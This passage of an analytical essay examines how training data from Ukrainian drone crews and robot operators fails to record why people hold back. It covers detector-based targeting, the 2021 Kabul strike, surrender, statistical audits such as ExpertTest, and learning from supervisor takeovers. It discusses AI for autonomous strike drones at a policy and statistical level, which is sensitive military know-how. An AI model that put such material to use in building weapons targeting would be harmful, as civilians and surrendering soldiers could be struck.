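Suppose drone crews come across 1,000 military vehicles, attack 600 and leave 400 alone. They might spare a vehicle because their own side has captured it, because it is carrying wounded people or because a commander wants to see where it goes. Annotators correctly label all 1,000 as "military vehicle".

A behavioural clone of the crews would at least learn that they hold back 40% of the time, even if it couldn't predict when. The detector doesn't learn this, because a vehicle the crew spared has the same label as one they destroyed. If the detector finds 70% of the 1,000 vehicles and someone connects it to a rule that attacks everything it finds, the result is 700 attacks, 280 of them on vehicles the crews would have spared. If engineers improve the detector until it finds 95%, it scores better on detection but does more harm, because the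 number of attacks on vehicles the crews would have spared rises to 380.

These numbers apply only if nobody reviews the detections. The ministry's rules require a crew to review each one, and the crew can still decline all 400.

The ministry's 70% is also only the share of targets found, and a program that marked every object on the screen would find 100%. The announcement gives no false alarm rate, which would matter more to a farmer whose tractor could be mistaken for a target.

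Restraint matters less for some of this data. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes a separate set of recordings, used mainly to develop drones that intercept other drones, and reports that one developer can automate 95% of an interception. A Shahed attack drone carries no crew, so the main reasons to hold back would be a friendly aircraft nearby or people below.

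### What the crew knows

Drone crews work under rules of engagement, which set out when they may use force and against whom. If an order forbids strikes on a village until six in the evening, the video from half past five looks the same as the video from half past six. A crew may also hold fire because they hear over the radio that one of their own patrols is crossing the field, because they remember seeing a family go into the cellar that morning, or because they aren't sure what they are looking at.

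Recordings may also lack context because OCHI was built to let commanders watch many drone feeds on one screen. A commander can see something in one drone's video and call off an attack by another drone. The second drone's recording would show the effect of the order but not the reason for it. An engineer might be able to recover the reason from the first drone's video, which is in the same archive, by matching the recordings by time and place if the exported data still included both. Anonymising the recordings protects soldiers who are still fighting, but it may also make this matching harder.

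Ukraine's drone units value their pilots' judgement highly. LSE IDEAS (2026), a think tank at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability. But the estimate concerns successful missions, so it doesn't show how much depends on a pilot's willingness to abandon a mission.

Context missing from the video can also make a crew less careful. The video doesn't show whether the crew was told, correctly, that a car belonged to a doctor or, falsely, that it belonged to the enemy.

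### Surrendering to a drone

The CSIS study opens by quoting a captured Russian soldier, who said he saw no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield until he surrendered: "Only drones, and there are lots and lots of them." A soldier in that position may have only a drone to surrender to. The Ukrainian government's "I Want to Live" programme has published instructions for doing so.

In the best-known case, Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier, was alone in a trench near Bakhmut in May 2023 with a Ukrainian drone overhead. He pleaded with the drone's crew by gesturing at the camera. They held off attacking and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender, and he followed it to the Ukrainian lines. The Wall Street Journal later interviewed both Anitin and the crew.

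The law of war required the crew to spare him once his intention to surrender was clear. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids attacks on people who clearly express this intention, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. It gives the same protection to someone too badly wounded to fight, who may be unable to raise an arm. The protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

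In Anitin's surrender, unlike the village and the radio call, the camera recorded the reason for holding back. A label such as "infantry" would still leave out that reason, since it fits a surrendering soldier as well as one who is shooting. Annotators would have to label what people are doing, and some may. Enabled Intelligence's labels include ground activity, and Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) says the data helps models recognise the behaviour of people as well as machines.

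The published examples mostly show evasion, however. UNITED24 Media mentions a soldier jumping out of the way and a driver swerving to avoid a drone. Such examples could help a drone keep tracking a moving target, but they don't teach it to recognise someone who has stopped trying to get away.

Armed forces can keep recordings of attacks they called off. In 2014, for example, the Israeli military published video of air strikes in Gaza that it said its crews had aborted after seeing civilians. Publishing such videos requires that someone saved the recordings and could identify them as aborted strikes. The videos don't show how often crews hold back, because a military chooses which recordings to release.

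### A mistaken strike in Kabul

Human crews also fail to hold back when they should. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, US forces used drones to follow a Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, believing its driver was helping the Islamic State prepare an attack. They fired a missile at it in the courtyard of a family home and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation.

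Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and reported that November that he had found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias: the people watching the car interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed. The video also showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought the child would have been easy to miss at the time.

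The video contained a reason for restraint, but a false belief from another source overrode it. In the loading bay, by contrast, the operator knew more than the camera recorded and was right to stop. Software that only looked for children might have warned the crew, so the case supports using recognition software to help people hold back. It gives much weaker support for letting software decide, because a program given the same false report about a white Toyota could have made the same mistake.

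The strike also shows how a wrong label can get into an archive. Three days afterwards, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake only on 17 September, after journalists had investigated. An annotator working in the first two weeks would have had official grounds for labelling the recording a successful strike. If nobody had corrected the label, a policy trained on successful strikes would have learned from that recording.

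### Are the declined strikes in the archives?

OCHI stores the video that crews send while flying, so its archive should include flights that ended without an attack. The ministry's announcement about Avengers Labs, Hunder's report on OCHI and DefenseScoop's article on Enabled Intelligence all describe the data's contents or purpose, but none mentions labeling the strikes that crews called off.

Without such labels, deliberate restraint would be hard to find. CSIS reports that only 10% to 20% of attacks succeeded when a person had to steer the drone all the way to the target. *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) attributes a large share of failures to jamming and other countermeasures. If, for example, 800 of 1,000 attack flights failed for technical reasons and crews called off another 20, a search for flights without a hit would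 return 820 recordings, and only 2.4% of them would show a crew choosing to hold back. The recordings also wouldn't show what would have happened if those 20 strikes had gone ahead.

Reward schemes may make the imbalance worse. Ukrainian drone units can submit video of their hits to a government programme, often called ePoints, and spend the points on new equipment. A unit therefore has good reason to save and submit footage of a vehicle it burned, and much less reason to do so with footage of one it left alone. The scheme does reward one kind of restraint. The Guardian reported in 2025 that it gives more points for capturing a soldier alive than for killing one.

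The claim that these rewards affect what the models learn is an inference. The programme could skew the clips that units submit without affecting the continuous video in OCHI or DELTA. The effect on training would depend on whether annotators work mainly from the submitted clips, and in its announcement, the ministry says only that most of the Avengers data comes from DELTA.

The simplest remedy is to save recordings of called-off attacks too, just as engineers could save failed robot demonstrations. A crew that called off an attack could choose a reason from a short list, such as "civilians", "surrender", "own forces" or "unsure". Steckler and Winter-Levy note that people with combat experience already annotate the data, so they could judge many of these cases. But an AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data are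 among the most expensive and time-consuming parts of the work. An army at war may prefer to put that effort into finding more targets.

### Jamming, losses and speed

Ukraine's main practical argument for autonomy is that Russia can block the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. According to CSIS, drones that navigate by themselves raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and one or two of them can do work that used to take eight or nine. Ukraine also has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and its commanders want to move them out of direct combat. CSIS calls that goal "an existential necessity". Fedorov said Ukraine "must outperform Russia in every technological cycle."

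Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American weapons company Anduril, also makes a moral argument. In an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI*, he asked, "What is the moral victory in being forced to use larger bombs," when a weapon that can get past jamming would strike precisely and harm fewer bystanders? He also points out that a landmine can't tell a school bus from a tank. A weapon with even a mediocre detector does discriminate better than a mine, but the crews in Ukraine are the more relevant comparison because autonomy would replace them.

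Jamming is also a better reason to let software follow a target than to let it choose one. If a crew picks a target and the signal fails near the end of the flight, software can finish the attack without having made the choice. But the crew can no longer call it off if a soldier drops his rifle or a child comes round the corner. Restraint can therefore be lost even when a person makes every decision to strike, if the software keeps going after that person can no longer see the target. Engineers could train the software to break off for a few visible reasons, and the archives may contain examples.

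Autonomous weapons raise moral and legal objections as well as doubts about whether they work. In a joint appeal in October 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". Gizmodo describes the more practical worry that soldiers may let drones strike more indiscriminately if no person on the battlefield is liable for the result. Even the word "autonomous" is ambiguous in this debate, and Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told UNITED24 Media that "There's a need, clearly, for clarity".

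Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the promise of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. But he adds that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

If Hoskins is right, the pressure would affect future training data too. Suppose the software recommends an attack and a tired operator agrees without looking closely. The recording then contains a human decision to strike, and a later model could learn from it as if it were independent judgement. Crews' recordings from 2022, before such recommendations were common, might be better evidence of when people hold back. UNITED24 Media quotes Danylo Tsvok, who runs the ministry's AI centre, as saying that software should be able to justify its proposals. That could help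 operators disagree, if they have time to read the justification.

### The Geneva decision

Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin writing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. A group of experts has two years to produce a text. The governments left open whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement.

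AI might be leading battlefield decisions before the experts' text is due in late 2028. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, has warned that this might happen as early as 2027, as Kakissis reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

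## The emergency-room audit: a statistical test for information missing from the record

Engineers who have only the finished log can sometimes tell whether the operators knew something it doesn't record. They find pairs of moments that look alike in the log but where the operator held back in only one, and then check which moment called for restraint. An operator could get one pair right by luck, but luck is a poor explanation for getting nearly every pair right.

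*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a statistical test called ExpertTest and applies it to emergency-room doctors' decisions.

### Swapping the experts' decisions

For each case, the test uses the recorded data $X$, the expert's decision $\hat{Y}$ and the outcome $Y$. It treats the decision as a prediction, so a doctor who admits a patient to hospital is predicting that the patient will need to be there. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to rule out, is

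$$H_0: \; Y \perp\!\!\!\perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

Under the null hypothesis, the expert's decision does not help predict the outcome among cases with the same recorded data. If it does help, and the decision did not itself change the outcome, the expert must have used something outside $X$ that matters to the outcome. Pausing at the sound of footsteps would therefore contradict the null hypothesis, but pausing for a ringing phone would not, because the phone has no bearing on the outcome.

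The procedure has five steps:

1. Pair up the cases whose recorded data are most alike.
2. Count the experts' errors in these pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the pair's two decisions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, always starting from the real data.
5. Find the share of these shuffled datasets that contain fewer errors than the real one, settling ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

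If the null hypothesis is true, two cases with identical records could just as well have received each other's decisions, so the real error count should be typical of the shuffled counts. If it is lower than almost all of them, the experts could tell apart cases with identical records.

ExpertTest can detect that experts are using unrecorded information even when their predictions are less accurate than an algorithm's. In one simulation, the outcome was the sum of a recorded number, a hidden number and some noise. The algorithm used the recorded number perfectly. The simulated expert knew both numbers but considered only whether each was positive or negative, and the expert's average squared error was twice the algorithm's (2.67 against 1.33). The test still detected the hidden information in 94% of 100 simulated datasets. When the researchers added the hidden number to the record, the test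 raised a false alarm in only 3%.

### Bleeding patients in three hospitals

The hospital study covered 3,617 patients who came to one of three emergency rooms between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A doctor had to admit each patient or send them home. Doctors can calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a measure of risk from 0 to 23. It depends on two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease or black stools, or has fainted with the bleed. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

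Alur and colleagues counted a patient as having an adverse outcome if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned for admission within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. In the table, sensitivity is the share of these patients whom a rule admits, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom it sends home.

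| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A hospital that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have made more correct decisions than the doctors and missed very few patients in danger. An administrator might conclude from these figures alone that the doctors' judgement added nothing.

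The paired patients are evidence against that conclusion. Swapping two decisions changes the number of errors only if both the decisions and the outcomes differ within the pair, so most pairs carry no information. The table shows how many pairs were informative and in how many of those the doctors admitted the right patient. All the pairs match exactly except 265 in the last row.

| Pairs | Informative pairs | Right patient admitted | Share right | p-value |
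|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 92% | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | 91% | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | 95% | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | 94% | below 0.001 |

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical score inputs, 44 were informative, and the doctors were right in 42 of them. No algorithm that receives only those nine inputs could have told the patients in a pair apart. The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, because they can ask. The score ignores this, and the hospital's electronic record may lack it too.

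The result applies only to the nine inputs, not to everything the hospital recorded. The score also sorts blood pressure and the other measurements into bands, so two "identical" patients could have differed in ways a doctor could see on an ordinary chart. When Alur and colleagues used the exact measurements, no two patients matched perfectly, but the doctors still did better than chance among the closest pairs (p = 0.015 for 100 pairs).

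The definition of the outcome is also open to question, because admission may itself lead to a procedure that the patient would not have had if sent home. That would make the doctors seem better informed than they were. This is less of a problem because a specialist usually decided on the procedure, rather than the emergency doctor who had admitted the patient. The researchers also could not track patients who were sent home and later visited a hospital outside the system.

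### Cases that match nothing else

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups with identical values on nine simple inputs. Most groups had only a handful of members. Groups this small are enough to show that doctors add information on average, but not to identify the patients for whom they add it.

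They therefore grouped patients whom a whole class of models cannot tell apart, even if their records differ. A group $S$ qualifies if every model $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\left|\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(X),\, Y \mid X \in S\big)\right| \le \alpha$$

for some small $\alpha$. Within the group, no model's predictions are more than slightly related to the outcome. For a class of simple decision trees, this reduced the 669 groups to seven, and the doctors' decisions were still related to the outcomes within them.

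The practical gain was modest. Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance. Their judgement was most useful in one of the seven groups. A rule that consulted doctors only for that group would automate 86% of decisions and cut the share of unnecessary admissions among low-risk patients from 77.0% to 53.6%. But it would admit only 97.4% of the patients with an adverse outcome, below the guideline minimum of 99%.

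Grouping cases by what models can distinguish makes the test usable on images, but it changes the meaning of a positive result. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared radiologists with eight leading programs on 500 chest X-rays. All eight programs diagnosed a partly or fully collapsed lung in 148 of them. Among these 148, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients without the condition and recognised 84.0% of those with it. The correct answer was the majority view of five other radiologists, which may have favoured the human readers.

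These radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the programs did, so whatever they used was in the image and the programs had failed to extract it. An engineer who applied this version of the test to robot video could not tell whether the recording lacks a cue or the models fail to extract it. A missing cue would require another sensor, while a cue the models fail to extract might require only a better model or more examples.

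### Decisions that change the outcome

Alur and colleagues assume that the expert's decision does not affect the outcome. This is roughly true when a doctor judges how badly a patient is bleeding, but an operator stops a cart to change what happens next.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted ExpertTest to decisions of this kind. They studied student advisers at Georgia State University, using data on 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They paired students with similar records at entry and swapped the advisers' actions, such as recommending a schedule, within each pair. Then they checked whether good grades or enrolment the next term were more closely related to the real actions than to the swapped ones. Five of the 20 types of action passed, and these made up two-thirds of all the advisers' actions.

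Schechtman and colleagues prove that such data alone cannot show that the advisers made good use of private knowledge. The action may have helped everyone equally, or the students who asked for a schedule may have already planned to return. Three of the five actions were associated with worse results, which could mean that they did harm or that advisers gave extra help to students in trouble. The advisers' written notes helped settle such questions. One adviser, for example, had arranged nearby classrooms for a student who could not walk far.

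An audit that used collisions as the outcome would reveal the least about the most careful operators. If advisers act on private knowledge and their actions help, the actions and outcomes will be related unless two effects cancel exactly, which Schechtman and colleagues consider quite rare. But restraint aims for exact cancellation. If an operator stops whenever someone is in the way, the stop cancels out the danger and no collisions occur. Every pair of approaches then has the same outcome, so swapping the decisions changes nothing.

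Researchers call this difficulty the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The hospitals could at least see whether patients they had sent home came back, but nobody can observe what a cart would have hit if its operator had not stopped it. An audit of restraint therefore needs a separate record of the hazard.

### Twenty pairs from a loading bay

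Suppose the loading bay has a security camera on the far side of the partition, and neither the operator nor the policy receives its video. Engineers search the cart's log for pairs of near-identical frames from different approaches, each recorded just before the operator's decision. They find 20 pairs in which the operator stopped on one approach and continued on the other, and the security camera shows a person on exactly one of the two approaches. In 17 of these pairs, the operator stopped on the approach with the person.

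If the operator had known nothing beyond what the frames show, the stop would have fallen on the right approach half the time. The probability of doing at least this well by chance is

$$P(\text{at least } 17 \text{ of } 20) = \frac{1140 + 190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. The four numbers in the numerator count the ways of getting 17, 18, 19 and 20 pairs right. The engineers could reasonably conclude that the operator had information that the frames lacked.

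This example is an illustration, and nobody appears to have published such an audit of a teleoperation log. The nearest work in robotics changes how operators record demonstrations. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends showing operators only what the robot records, partly because this makes it easier to find decisions that the images do not support. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026), all the policies for box-pushing mobile robots did substantially better when the operators had seen only the robot's live camera stream than when they had seen more than the policy would. That comparison measures how much the difference in view harms the policy, which ExpertTest cannot do, but it requires a second round of recording.

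Engineers could not tell from the 17 pairs what the operator knew. The operator might have heard footsteps or a radio call, or seen a reflection too faint to affect the matching. To narrow this down, engineers would need other evidence, for instance from replaying the recordings to a second operator.

The p-value also doesn't measure how much the missing information is worth. Getting 170 of 200 pairs right gives a much smaller p-value than getting 17 of 20 right, even though the success rate is the same. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a measure based on how much the extra information could improve decisions. For a cart, that measure would have to include how bad it is to hit someone and how bad it is to stop unnecessarily.

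### Rare stops and video that never repeats

Twenty informative pairs may be hard to collect. If operators stop on one approach in 1,000, engineers need about 20,000 approaches to get 20 stops. Even then, the test can miss a real effect. In simulations by Alur and colleagues, when an expert was right in 70% of pairs, the test failed to detect the expert about half the time with 20 pairs and about a fifth of the time with 40. A negative result from a small log is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

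Each stop provides only one independent pair, because all its frames reflect one decision. A two-second pause contains 60 frames at 30 frames a second. If an engineer counted 20 of them as separate pairs, a single lucky stop with a probability of one in two would appear to have a probability of about one in a million.

Matching is harder still because two frames of video are almost never identical. Engineers would have to reduce each frame to a list of numbers and pair the closest lists. In the theory behind ExpertTest, the upper bound on the distance between paired cases shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $d$ is the length of the list. Halving that bound requires $2^d$ times as much data, which is 8 times as much for 3 numbers and over a billion times as much for 30, the smaller of the two sizes to which de Haan's group compressed a game screen. Real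 frames may cluster more closely than this worst case assumes, which would reduce the data needed.

Poor matches produce false alarms. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases, each described by three numbers, with an expert who had no private information. When they forced every case into a pair, the test wrongly detected private information every time, because the expert was responding to recorded differences between the paired cases. In the loading bay, a shoe visible under the partition in one frame but not in the paired frame would have the same effect. The engineers might then buy a microphone to capture a cue that the camera had already recorded.

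*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022) offers an alternative test that needs no record of the hazard. It compares a behavioural clone with a policy trained by a method that filters out lingering disturbances. If the two differ greatly despite plenty of data, a hidden influence that carries over from one moment to the next has probably affected the recorded actions. The comparison worked in a simulated moon lander. It is better at detecting gusts of wind than footsteps, because someone walking past once may leave no lasting pattern.

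Another approach, from *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025), fits one model of people's decisions and one of the outcomes at each of several sites, then tests whether the two models vary together across sites. If they do, a hidden factor may be influencing both the decisions and the outcomes. A company with robots in dozens of warehouses might have enough sites to try this, but it would still need to record outcomes that the operators' stops had not prevented.

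### How large would a hidden factor have to be?

Engineers can also calculate how imperfect the matching would have to be to explain away a result. They can use a model described in *Tilted sensitivity analysis in matched observational studies* (2025), which the statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced in 1987. The model sets a limit, $\Gamma$, on how far the odds of a decision may differ between two cases that look alike. *Sensitivity Analysis for Attributable Effects in Case² Studies* (2024) explains that $\Gamma = 1$ means there is no hidden bias.

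Suppose a small visible difference within the loading-bay pairs made the operator more likely to stop on the approach with the person. The chance of a correct stop without private information could then be as high as $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$.

| $\Gamma$ | Highest chance of a correct stop in each pair | Chance of at least 17 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.13% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 6.0% |

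By the usual 5% standard, the conclusion holds until $\Gamma$ reaches about 1.9. The calculation can't show whether the matching is good enough to keep $\Gamma$ below that value, so an analyst has to judge that from the frames. *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Flexible Matched Designs* (2024) shows that when matches are inexact, the limit has to cover both the hidden factors and the quality of the matching. The result also depends on how the analyst models the bias. In one simulated setting in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026), the largest $\Gamma$ that a finding could withstand was 2.64 under one model and 3.05 under another.

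The same reasoning can bound the outcomes of a new policy. Suppose operators stopped on 50 of 1,000 approaches and hit something on 10 of the other 950. If the cart never stopped, the number of collisions would depend on how many of the 50 stops had prevented one, which nobody observed. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest factor by which a hazard could have raised the odds that the operator stopped.

| $\Gamma$ | Most collisions to expect in 1,000 approaches without stopping |
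|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 6 | 13 |
| 20 | 19 |
| no limit | 60 |

A $\Gamma$ of 2 is less cautious than it may sound, because it assumes that operators are poor at recognising danger. The 17 to 3 split in the paired frames corresponds to a factor of about 6, and the factor could be far higher for an operator who stopped for every hazard they heard. The better the operators' judgement, the less we can infer from the log about what would happen without it.

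Most robots also make many decisions in a row, which widens the range of possible results. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives useful worst-case limits when a hidden factor mainly affects one decision in the sequence. A cart that decides once per approach whether to stop would fit this assumption fairly well. The paper tests the method on simulations of sepsis treatment and of support for autistic children.

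In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) derive the tightest possible limits for some problems that go on indefinitely, but the limits are difficult to compute exactly, so the researchers rely on approximations. Existing methods give extremely conservative limits when a hidden factor persists from one decision to the next, according to *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022). A bias by a factor of 1.1 in each of 100 decisions could multiply to a factor of nearly 14,000. A supervisor's morning warning about a pressurised pipe is this kind of hidden factor, because it may affect every movement an operator makes near the pipe that day.

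## Takeovers, replays and interviews: finding the missing reasons with the operators' help

The paired frames from the loading bay could show that the operator knew something the log lacked, but not what it was. Operators can often supply the answer. Engineers can note where operators step in while supervising the trained policy, show the recordings to one of the original operator's colleagues, or ask the original operator about a particular stop.

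### Where the supervisor and the policy part

A takeover marks a moment when a supervisor would no longer do what the policy is doing. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) used takeovers to train a driving policy. The policy drove until the supervisor judged the situation unsafe. The supervisor then steered back to safety and returned control, and only the supervisor's commands were added to the training set. In DAgger, by contrast, the expert doesn't fully control the machine, which Kelly and colleagues expected to make people's commands worse because drivers rely on the car's response.

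The policy had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. It started from 10,000 examples of human driving and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, it learned more quickly to avoid collisions and stay on the road than policies trained with DAgger or plain behavioural cloning did.

The notation in *HG-DAgger* makes clear that the supervisor knows more than the policy. The data from round $i$ is

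$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(\mathcal{O}(x_t),\, \pi_H(x_t)) \,:\, g(x_t) = 1\}$$

where $x_t$ is the full situation at time $t$, $\pi_H(x_t)$ is the supervisor's command, and $g(x_t)$ is 1 when the supervisor is in control. $\mathcal{O}(x_t)$ is the part of the situation that the policy can observe. The supervisor decides to take over on the basis of $x_t$, but the training set keeps only $\mathcal{O}(x_t)$. If a sound prompted the correction, the correction enters the log and the sound doesn't.

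Suppose the cart that never stops makes another 1,000 approaches to the loading bay, with a person behind the partition in 50 of them. In 30 of those cases, a supervisor hears the person in time and stops the cart. Adding these stops to the training set brings it to 80 stops and 950 decisions to go on. The images look the same in all of them, so the cart can't learn to stop only when someone is there. If the retrained cart always picks the most likely action, it still never stops. Each further round adds 30 stops, so after 30 rounds in total there are 950 of each, and after one more the cart always stops.

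The takeovers are still useful for deciding where to investigate. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and recorded how much their outputs disagreed at each takeover, a measure they call "doubt". Doubt should be high in situations that the training data barely covers. At the loading bay, it would probably be low, because the training data contains many similar images. A takeover when doubt is low is therefore a good place to look for a missing cue, though Kelly and colleagues did not use the measure for this.

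### What a supervisor's silence means

Supervisors spend most of their time not intervening, and this may also be informative. In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed treating whatever a robot does without interruption as good enough, and its last few actions before a takeover as bad. They tested this on a tenth-scale car that had to make a sharp right turn, labelling the last 15 steps (about 3 metres) before each takeover as bad.

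The car learned to turn without collisions from 311 samples of human control, using a method that also learned from the times when the human did not intervene. Kelly's method needed only 223 samples, but its policy weaved because it had trained largely on swerves away from walls. Its steering was about 60% jerkier than the first policy's.

But a supervisor's silence shows only what they will tolerate. The car averaged 67.5 centimetres from obstacles when the human drove and 39.6 centimetres under the policy that learned from silence. The policies trained by the other methods also drove closer to obstacles than the human did, so learning from silence is not the only explanation. Still, training a policy to be just good enough does little to make it reproduce the human's wider margin.

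A supervisor who did not take over may also have failed to notice a problem. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervised simulated cars. They sometimes reacted too slowly, or saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

The researchers collected more than 2,200 interventions on a simulated highway and used them to compare several ways of learning.

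| Method | Treatment of silence | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road | Average distance (simulator units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer's method | Approval, except shortly before a takeover | 100% | 130 |
| HG-DAgger | Ignored | 85% | 510 |
| Zhu's method | Weighed by how late the supervisor tended to be | 34% | 928 |

For the method in the last row, supervisors answered one simple question after each takeover, rating how late it had been on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or was unavoidable. These ratings made a large difference. When the researchers replaced them with the lateness they had planned, the share of runs that ended early rose from 34% to 58%.

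Late takeovers can improve learning. In a simulated drawer-opening task, *TimelyDAgger* (2026) found that retrained policies succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had waited until step 80, with the same amount of expert data. Waiting probably concentrated the corrections on the part of the task that the policy couldn't do. The delay was harmless in simulation, but on a real robot, the takeover that is best for learning may come too late to prevent harm.

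### Supervisors who are slow, or too quick

Supervising a policy that rarely fails is monotonous. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. A supervisor who has watched a cart make 200 uneventful approaches is in a similar position. If the cart is moving at 20 centimetres a second and the supervisor needs three seconds to notice a problem and stop it, it travels another 60 centimetres. Kelly and colleagues note that their method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

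Showing supervisors what the robot is about to do can give them more time to react. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) displayed the next 1.5 seconds of a robot arm's planned movement in a headset so the operator could take over before an error. They also trained the policy to prefer the operator's movement to the one it had planned. With five sessions of corrections per condition, a diffusion policy averaged a 70.3% success rate, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. Early corrections did not help consistently without the preference training. When the researchers simply cloned the corrections, early ones worked better than late ones on two tasks, equally well on one and worse on another.

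The preview helps preserve restraint only if the supervisor knows about the hazard. Someone watching several carts on a silent screen would see the planned movement towards the partition and find nothing wrong with it. A remote driver at Vay, who can hear the street, would be better placed to notice a hazard. Vay says its remote drivers can also act as safety drivers and provide feedback for training, but it has not published results.

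Supervisors can also be too quick to intervene. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps.

A robot waiting for a person to move also makes no progress. A supervisor who doesn't see the person may take over and continue the task, and the log then contains a human correction that trains the policy to stop waiting. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test such a case, but their results make it plausible.

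The corrections can also be poor. In the same study, people's corrections were worse than both their own demonstrations and the actions of a well-trained reference policy. *ROVE* (2026) reports that human control of humanoid robots is especially poor at the moment of takeover. Engineers should therefore be wary of treating the first second after a takeover as an example of careful behaviour.

Some newer methods assume less about what it means when an operator doesn't intervene. *MILE* (2025) models when and how people intervene, then uses that model to estimate what a lack of intervention implies about the robot's action. For a real arm that had to fit a block into a hole, the researchers collected only 18 corrected runs, three in each of six rounds. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) found that policies trained only to avoid takeovers do well when the takeovers are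 informative and get worse as they become less so. The loading-bay takeovers would be less informative because of the 20 approaches in which the supervisor did not hear the person in time.

### Learning from takeovers in a box factory

Takeovers have helped produce some very capable robots. $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles cardboard boxes for a factory. In the box task, two arms fold a flat sheet into a box, attach a label and place the box in a crate within ten minutes.

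The team twice let the policy practise and then retrained it. Each round of practice produced 600 runs without help and 360 in which an expert could take over. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The final policy folded the box in about 90% of attempts and labelled it in about 90%.

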